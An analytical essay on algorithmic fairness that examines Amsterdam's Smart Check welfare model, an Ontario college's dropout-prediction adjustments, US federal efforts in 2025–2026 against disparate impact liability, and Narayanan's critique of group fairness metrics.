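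From 2019 the city developed a model to take over the initial review from caseworkers. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. Officials also hoped to show that a city could do better than the national government had in the childcare benefits scandal.

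The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect.

The model was trained to predict whether city staff had judged an application "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had misjudged one group more often than another, the model could learn to do the same.

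### Choosing which errors to share out

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Applicants without Dutch nationality | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

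The model appears biased against foreigners in the first three rows and against Dutch people in the last, a conflict much like the one in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose the second row, the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so each group should bear the same burden. It rejected the last row, which it considered a measure of the model's efficiency.

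The false positive share is the percentage of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, whereas the usual false positive rate counts only applicants who did not need investigating. The table implies that about 60% of the foreign applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones did need investigating. If the city had reached its goal of a 14% false positive share in both groups, the groups would have borne equal burdens overall, but the model would still have wrongly flagged 35% of the foreign applicants who did not need investigating (14 ÷ 40), compared with 26% of the Dutch ones (14 ÷ 53).

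### The correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on recent applications. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's own metric, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

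The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and so avoided part of the framing trap. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the analysts reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 Western applicants needed investigating. Counting each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 would make the non-Western group equivalent to one with 50 of each. Opposite adjustments would do the same for the Western group. The model would then be less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as warning signs. The method removes the difference between the groups whether it came from applicants' mistakes or from caseworkers' prejudices.

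It worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between Dutch and foreign applicants in the share of flags that were wrong had grown. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap, which the city had not checked for, grew too.

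The proofs that fairness metrics conflict do not show that narrowing one gap must widen another, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. A more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once. But reweighting gave Amsterdam's model no new information about applicants, so there was little reason to expect that result there.

### The pilot

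In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned, in the opposite direction:

| Who decided | Whom they wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model, test data | Men and foreign nationals |
| Reweighted model, test data | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

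The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. One reason was that the cut-off suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases had needed investigating. In ordinary practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so this cut-off flagged too many applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising it. The change in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not identify a cause.

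Some of the 22% difference may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. The difference could easily be a coincidence if the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, but coincidence would be an unlikely explanation if it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women.

According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation of the pilot found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. By contrast, Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective".

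The journalists' account of the model's effectiveness has better support than the city's, because the journalists published the totals the city gave them, while the city's account gives no figures. The city also could not compare the model with caseworkers screening the same applications, because the model had replaced them during the pilot. The two accounts differ less on bias than they seem to, because a model can do worse for women in one summer's data without anyone being able to tell whether it would do so again. The journalists' figures also have a weakness, because the journalists could not check them against individual records and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results.

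### The objections and the decision to stop

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members, had already advised the city to abandon the model. Its members included benefit recipients, whom the model would be used to assess, and people from groups that represent them. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, and it gave its advice in March 2022 after two more meetings.

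The council gave three main reasons. It thought it was discriminatory to treat facts such as a person's year of birth as signs of fraud, and disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control.

The city responded to the first objection by removing age and some other variables from the model. The other two were objections to having a model at all, so its data scientists could not answer them by changing it, and the city carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved, and thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal.

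The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected. He warned that correcting for nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also questioned whether a city should judge its residents in this way at all. Elected councillors learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, when the city was about to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the city was informing councillors rather than asking them.

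In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. De Koning had wanted another year or so to improve it. The city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but existing staff did much of the work, and the cost of their time is hard to calculate.

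The bias continued after the project ended because the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always said so.

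She and other advocates wanted the city to address other problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Testing Smart Check's error rates would not have led the city to consider this nearly opposite use of prediction.

### A college that cannot change its model

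Amsterdam built its own model and could retrain it, but many public bodies buy their systems from companies whose contracts do not allow retraining. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what such an institution can still do, using records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college uses software to predict which new students will not complete their programmes, so that advisers can offer them help.

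The researchers could not experiment on the college's actual system, so they built a replica of the same general type and adjusted its results without examining its inner workings or retraining it. They had records of 168,550 students and kept 42,138 for the final test. They tried six published methods, some of which they had to adapt, on three characteristics: age, gender, and whether a student was Canadian ("domestic") or international. In the table, "missed" means the share of students who did not complete their programme and whom the system had not flagged.

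| Adjustment | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Domestic students missed | International students missed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% | – |
| Tune a single cut-off | 20.6% | 8.4% | 49.9% | 56.4% | 942 |
| Adjust scores separately for each group | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% | 0 |
| Reverse borderline predictions | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% | 1,141 |
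| Reverse predictions with high "bias scores" | 24.4% | 8.8% | 43.8% | 55.1% | 76 |
| Correct one group using a substitute model | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% | 706 |
| Flag about half of each group | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% | 15,485 |

Only the last adjustment came close to demographic parity. It also missed far fewer students, but it flagged half of the international students who would have completed their programmes anyway. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

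Two adjustments widened the gap in flags. Both favoured the group treated as "disadvantaged", which the researchers had programmed to be the smaller group. That group was international students, whom the system already flagged less often.

McConvey and colleagues therefore describe the corrections as helping a group that was already ahead. But advisers offer help to flagged students, and by that standard international students were already behind, because the system missed a larger share of struggling international students than of other struggling students. The substitute model raised the share of struggling international students it missed from 56% to 77%, so the correction was a mistake whether a flag is a stigma or a benefit.

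The researchers then set both methods to favour the group that the system flagged more often. The borderline method cut the gap in flags from 16 percentage points to just under nine. It also narrowed the gap in missed cases, missing 50% of struggling domestic students and 46% of struggling international students, although the domestic share had risen. The substitute-model method no longer changed any predictions.

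Among students who would complete their programmes, the unadjusted system needlessly flagged 3.4% of women and 6.9% of men. Reversing predictions with high bias scores cut these figures to 0.2% and 0.5%, which almost closed the gap, but it did so by removing most of the flags. As a result, the share of struggling students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. A college that tracked only needless flags would think it had made its system fairer. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the metrics on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

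None of the methods reliably helped students whose gender the college had recorded as unknown, a category that included both non-binary students and students whose gender data was missing. The system needlessly flagged a third of the students in this category who would succeed. The test data included only 42 such students, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

The college cannot change which facts the model uses, which past students it learns from, or what it predicts. The last may matter most, because the recorded outcome groups students who fail their courses with those who run out of money or transfer to another college. These students need different help, or none, and adjusting the scores cannot separate them again.

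McConvey and colleagues blame much of what went wrong on the college's dependence on a vendor, but their experiment only partly supports this. They did not try correcting the replica from the inside, so they cannot show that full access would have produced better results. They also argue that a college in this position could not detect a correction that favours the wrong group, but they detected it themselves by comparing flag rates, using scores, group labels and outcomes that the college also has. The college may lack the staff or inclination to check, but the contract does not prevent it from doing so.

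### How much two cases can show

In both cases, comparing groups revealed problems that people might otherwise have missed. Amsterdam learned that both its caseworkers and its model were biased. In Ontario, looking at both kinds of error showed the researchers that the adjustment for gender had backfired. These findings support the defenders of metrics, and so does the way Smart Check ended. The Participation Council's objections had not stopped the project in March 2022, but evidence of bias gave the alderman a reason to stop it in November 2023.

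Critics can draw a different lesson from the same events, that a technical question can displace a political one. The events are better evidence for this than the papers of 2018 and 2019 had offered. The council had asked whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all, but the city spent another year and a half finding out whether it could profile them evenly. If the pilot had shown equal rates, the city would probably have kept the model, and the council's objections about proportion and democratic control would have been just as strong. The political question was not completely displaced, however, because elected councillors debated the project before agreeing to end it.

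There is less evidence on this point from Ontario. McConvey and colleagues describe colleges turning to such software as their public funding falls, and recommend giving student boards authority over the fairness criteria. But they worked with past records and did not ask students what they thought of being flagged or whether they wanted the system.

The evidence also supports the critics' doubts about using metrics as constraints. Amsterdam's correction failed when it was first used on real applicants, and most of the Ontario adjustments did little or caused harm even in the test data. But the Amsterdam pilot tested one method once, with a badly chosen cut-off and a few months of data. The Ontario adjustments were never used in a working system, so nobody knows whether the more successful ones would have lasted. Neither project tried changing the target variable, which had removed most of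 the excess illness among Black patients in the hospital study.

Amsterdam is a stronger case than most because the city was careful and unusually open, so its failure is hard to attribute to neglect. Rotterdam came to a similar conclusion about its own welfare model. The city reports in the Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms used by Dutch authorities, that it is "currently not possible" to develop a model that fits its policy. But both cities were trying to use records of earlier investigations to decide whom to investigate. Their experience is a weaker guide to systems that offer people help, or to systems whose predictions can be checked against something better than officials' past suspicions.

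## Disparate impact under attack and the case for judging whole institutions, 2025–2026

Amsterdam ended Smart Check because comparisons between groups gave officials reason to think it discriminated. Since *Griggs*, disparate impact law has given American employers and lenders a legal reason to take such comparisons seriously, because it can require them to justify an unequal result. The federal government has been trying to end that duty since April 2025, arguing that it leads to racial preferences. Narayanan, whose politics are very different, has argued that comparing groups was always too narrow a way to pursue justice.

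### The executive order and the rules that followed

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order required agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, review those already under way and reconsider earlier court settlements that relied on the doctrine. It required the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose such liability.

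A president cannot repeal a statute, so the effect has depended on where the doctrine comes from in each area of law:

| Area | Source of the doctrine | Federal action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | *Griggs* and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 | Agencies give enforcement low priority | Workers can still sue |
| Organisations with Justice Department grants | The department's own rules | Department deleted the rules in December 2025 | Claims of intentional discrimination |
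| Credit | A regulation from 1977 | New rule with an effective date of 21 July 2026 | Two lawsuits against the new rule |
| Housing | A 2015 Supreme Court decision | Proposal of January 2026 to delete the housing department's rules | Courts can still hear claims |

The second row shows the clearest loss for supporters of the doctrine. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that private citizens could not sue under the Justice Department's rules on unintended effects, so only the government could enforce them. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed the rules without inviting public comment, using an exception for rules about grants. It had rarely enforced them. From 2020 to 2024 it had just over 100 active investigations and reviews under Title VI, and it did not record how many were only about disparate impact. The repeal therefore removed less protection in practice than on paper, but enforcement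 of the rules also cannot have burdened many organisations.

In credit, the two sides disagree about whether Congress allowed disparate-impact claims in the 1970s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau argues in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the credit statute lacks the language about effects found in other statutes under which courts have accepted the doctrine. But a Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The National Consumer Law Center, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, says 50 years of consistent authority support that reading. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

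The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) by the law firm Husch Blackwell. It adopted the proposal unchanged. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued. Theirs was the second suit over the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The National Consumer Law Center represents the plaintiffs, and its article *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their case. They argue that mortgage lenders still reject applicants of colour more often than White applicants, whatever their credit score, income or loan size. They also object that the new rule restricts special credit programmes for groups that lenders have underserved. These programmes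 can openly select by race or sex, so they are easier to describe as group preferences than the effects test is.

The federal housing department (HUD 2026) had not finalised its January proposal by August. That month, it also proposed deleting similar rules for organisations that receive its grants, and it invited new comments only on this second proposal.

### Colorado and the charge of false results

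States can pass their own anti-discrimination laws, and in 2024 Colorado passed a broad one on AI. The original act required developers and users of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's effective date.

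In December 2025 Trump signed another order, directed at state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's law, saying the law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid different effects on protected groups. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reports that civil rights advocates feared the new federal policies would make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory systems.

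The charge of false results is much stronger against a law that requires equal rates than against one that requires developers to investigate unequal ones. If 50% of one group and 20% of another will miss court, making the groups' average scores equal makes the scores less accurate. But a gap between groups can also be the first sign that a result is misleading, as it was with the hospital algorithm, whose target the researchers then changed. A duty to take reasonable care could lead a developer to make that kind of change.

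### Do parity rules amount to group preferences?

Trump's April order describes disparate impact as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. This exaggerates the law, which lets employers keep practices that the job requires. But the objection doesn't depend on the exaggeration, because a law can encourage quotas without requiring them if defending a good test costs an employer more than abandoning it.

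Suppose a company's test selects 100 of 200 applicants from one group and 60 of 200 from another, an impact ratio of 0.6. The test is a good measure of ability to do the job, so the company would probably win a lawsuit. But a lawsuit would cost $1 million to defend, and the company expects a 10% chance of one each year, for an average cost of $100,000 a year. It could instead quietly take 20 applicants from the second group who failed the test, which would raise the ratio to 0.8. If weaker work from those hires costs $50,000 a year, this quota is cheaper than risking a lawsuit. People with better results then lose jobs because of their race, which the 1991 Act was supposed to prevent. The Justice Department complains that the law "seems to both forbid and require the same conduct".

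The department also makes a constitutional argument. The guarantee of equal protection restricts the government's own use of race. An organisation has to count its results by race to know whether it risks liability, and may then change them to reduce the risk. In the department's view, the government is therefore pushing organisations to do something it could not lawfully do itself. The racial categories are also crude. "Asian", for example, covers people with very different histories.

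Supporters reply that a company can often close a gap without considering any applicant's race, by dropping a requirement that the job does not need. Duke Power's high-school diploma requirement would have excluded about two-thirds of North Carolina's White men as well as most of its Black men, so abolishing it would have helped both groups. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general defended the doctrine along these lines in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that it exposes disguised prejudice, removes needless barriers and applies only to harm that an organisation cannot justify, and they point out that a president and federal agencies cannot rewrite laws that Congress passed. That last point is a good answer about employment, but it does not settle the dispute over credit, which is about what Congress passed.

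The attorneys general go too far in claiming that civil rights laws do not pit some people against others. If a company with 100 vacancies replaces its hiring test, some applicants who would have been hired under the old test will not be hired under the new one. Whether they have a legitimate complaint depends on whether the old test measured their ability to do the job.

Some opponents would also object to choosing a neutral rule because of its racial effect. That objection would apply even to the researchers who changed the hospital algorithm's target, since a racial gap had led them to look for a new one. But the new algorithm ranked every patient by predicted illness, regardless of race, so it is hard to see whom it treated unfairly.

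Neither side has shown how often employers respond to the doctrine by adopting quotas and how often by improving their tests. The Justice Department wrote that limited data made it difficult to quantify its rule's costs and benefits. New York's experience suggests that some employers neither adopt quotas nor improve their tests, but keep their figures private.

The department accepts that statistics on unequal outcomes can help to prove intentional discrimination, and it kept a rule that grant recipients should have racial data available. But such evidence helps little with algorithms that nobody designed to discriminate. Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) summarises a paper in which Edwin Eboigbe matches three sources of algorithmic bias with different legal theories. Rules that someone deliberately wrote fall under the law of intentional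 discrimination, patterns learned from skewed records under disparate impact, and untested design choices, such as what to predict, under a duty to investigate that courts have barely developed. The hospital algorithm's developers chose to predict cost without any apparent wish to harm Black patients. If the law covered only intent, a statistical study like Obermeyer and colleagues' would be unlikely to lead to liability.

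### Why fairness became the main question

Conservative officials object that group comparisons lead institutions to do too much about inequality, while Narayanan argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that they have led reformers to attempt too little. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he argues, courts would still have been using forecasts to decide whether to jail people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Defendants would still have struggled to understand or challenge their scores. Narayanan does not say whether such detention is wrong, only that the question received much less attention than the racial gap.

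He explains the popularity of fairness by what it offered each of the groups that took it up:

| Group | What fairness offered |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists and statisticians | A clean mathematical problem, separate from the organisation using the tool |
| Legal scholars | New puzzles within established discrimination law |
| Journalists | Disparities that readers immediately recognised as wrong |
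| Civil rights groups and scholars of inequality | A newsworthy way to return to old problems |
| Advocates of redistribution | A way to present it as enforcing existing law, without another partisan fight |
| Companies | A demand that small technical changes could satisfy |

Narayanan calls the escape from partisan politics a "mirage". In 2016 journalists found that White residents of the areas they studied were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods by cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the result was unjust because it perpetuated the effects of segregation, but he sees no scientific way to decide how much of that history one company should make up for. A researcher can write a fairness definition to support almost any answer. He thinks the public has to decide, and that scholars should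 try to persuade people instead of looking for a better formula.

He also recalls Solon Barocas's 2017 warning that many fairness methods might be affirmative action in disguise and would provoke resistance once people noticed. The April 2025 order makes a similar accusation against disparate impact. But the accusation fits fairness metrics better than the doctrine, which Congress debated openly and wrote into employment law in 1991. The federal campaign has also fallen short of the public debate Narayanan wants. One department changed its rules without asking for comments, while another made no changes after receiving tens of thousands of them.

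### Three causes of lasting harm

Narayanan credits the fairness movement with some successes. Amazon, for example, abandoned a résumé-screening program after finding that it was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor areas. But he finds few cases in which treating the problem as discrimination was enough to solve it, and gives three reasons.

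One problem is that the institution itself may not work. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether the software predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, which scores applicants from videos, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. An impact ratio could easily fail to reveal this problem, because even a program that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample. Discrimination law would not address it either, because a test that is equally useless for everybody has no disparate impact for an employer to justify.

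Narayanan thinks employers use such tools because their older hiring methods did not work well either, which makes correcting the software's bias "a bandage for a bandage". The tools are also most common in low-paid work, such as in shops and call centres, so poorer people have to put up with them more often, which an audit of a single tool would not reveal.

Another cause is the lack of a way to challenge decisions. Narayanan's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which made Amsterdam anxious to build a fair system. In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay all the benefits they had received, sometimes over small mistakes in their paperwork. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A good appeals process could have given these families their money back, which equal error rates would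 not have done. The parents had a formal right to appeal, but for years the Dutch courts upheld the authority's demands.

The scandal also involved discrimination. The Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality when selecting cases for scrutiny. A parent who won an appeal could have recovered the money without learning why the authority had picked that family. Showing the reason required evidence about many cases.

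The remaining cause is political disagreement, as in the Amazon case. Narayanan notes that redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States, which limits what any fairness method can achieve there.

### Designing an algorithmic bureaucracy

Narayanan proposes studying the whole organisation that uses an algorithm, including the officials who set its policy, the staff who deal with the public and the people subject to its decisions. He calls such an organisation an "algorithmic bureaucracy", a term he takes from earlier researchers. Many engineers imagine that officials first state their goals, and that a computer can then find the policy that best achieves them and apply it to each person.

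Narayanan objects that officials rarely know their goals so precisely. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people discover how much they value freedom or security by choosing between actual policies. Developers have to give a machine-learning model its goal in advance, so if officials cannot state one, the developers may choose whatever is convenient, as they did at CarCorp. Narayanan reports that algorithms for allocating donated organs have favoured the greatest total benefit over other moral considerations, without much public debate. He proposes letting people see what each goal would lead to, and revising the goal accordingly, while the developers are still building the system.

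He would also measure harms that researchers usually leave out, such as the harm of jail. Anyone setting a cut-off for detention has to weigh that harm against the harm of crime. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of various crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk. People might answer differently if they faced a real choice, but the study addresses the purpose of detention, which comparing error rates cannot do.

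Prediction costs money. Suppose a city has $100,000 for a support programme that costs $1,000 a person. If it spends $30,000 on a predictive model, it can help 70 people, and if 90% of them are in serious need, it reaches 63 people in serious need. Without the model, it can help 100 people, and even if only 70% of them are in serious need, it reaches 70. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding a programme does more good than predicting need more accurately.

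Staff who deal with the public also need room for judgement, because no policy covers every case. Narayanan hopes software will eventually explain its decisions, handle simple appeals and pass unusual cases to a person. Until then, he thinks predictive tools should support human decision-makers rather than replace them.

### Can anyone judge an institution without comparing groups?

Much of this needs no comparison between groups. A researcher can ask whether a hiring test predicts good work, whether jail does more harm than it prevents, or whether people can get a wrong decision reversed. These questions would matter even if everyone were of the same race, and a system that fails on them is bad even if it treats everyone equally.

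But group comparisons are still necessary for finding out who is harmed by an institution's failures. Suppose an agency wrongly cuts off benefits for 100 people in each of two groups. In one group 60 people appeal, in the other only 20 do, and every appeal succeeds. That leaves 40 people in the first group and 80 in the second without their money. Comparing only the number of wrongful cutoffs and the success rate of appeals would miss this difference, because both are the same for the two groups.

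Narayanan's own evidence includes a comparison of this kind. After Kentucky introduced its bail tool, releases rose more for White defendants than for Black defendants. Stevenson found that this was mainly because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. Comparing the groups was necessary to find the statewide gap, but someone who looked only at that gap might have blamed individual judges for treating Black defendants more harshly.

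Studying a whole institution is also expensive and usually requires its cooperation. A journalist can calculate an impact ratio from four numbers, but the research Narayanan proposes might need internal records, interviews and experiments, all of which an institution with something to hide can refuse. This research could also reproduce the problem he sees in fairness metrics. Narayanan admits that cost-benefit analysis can hide value judgments, and that opponents of regulation have often used it because a rule's costs are easier to count than its benefits.

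### Who would lose the data

Structural critics of fairness metrics rely on group statistics at least as much as the metrics' defenders do. They use gaps in wealth, schooling and health to argue that a decision that looks fair can prolong injustice. If governments stopped recording these gaps, the metrics and much of the critics' evidence would both be lost.

Federal policy has moved in more than one direction. In May 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau scaled back a planned collection of data on small-business lending. Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* (2026) reports that the collection now covers fewer lenders and fewer types of loan and asks for less information about each. The bureau's stated reason, quoted in KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), was that a long-term system should start with core products and lenders. The broader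 version had never taken effect, so researchers lost data they were expecting but did not yet have.

But in August 2025 Trump had ordered the Education Department to collect more data on college admissions (NECHE, *President Trump's Initial Executive Orders and Presidential Memoranda*, 2026), because he suspected that colleges were still using race. His administration was therefore looking for evidence of discrimination in group data, even though it objects to treating unequal outcomes as discrimination.

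Those figures should be read with the same care as any fairness metric. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 70. From one group, it admits 40 people who scored 90 and 60 people who scored 75, for an average of 81. From another, it admits 10 people who scored 90 and 90 people who scored 75, for an average of 76.5. An official might conclude that the college had lowered its standard for the second group, although it applied the same cut-off to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel described this problem, called inframarginality, in error rates.

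The greater loss may be in private records. The Justice Department notes that an organisation may not know about unequal outcomes unless it investigates, and counts the cost of investigating as a burden of the old rules. Without the threat of liability, a lender or employer has less reason to investigate. Outsiders would then have fewer figures to request, whether to calculate an impact ratio or to study the whole institution.
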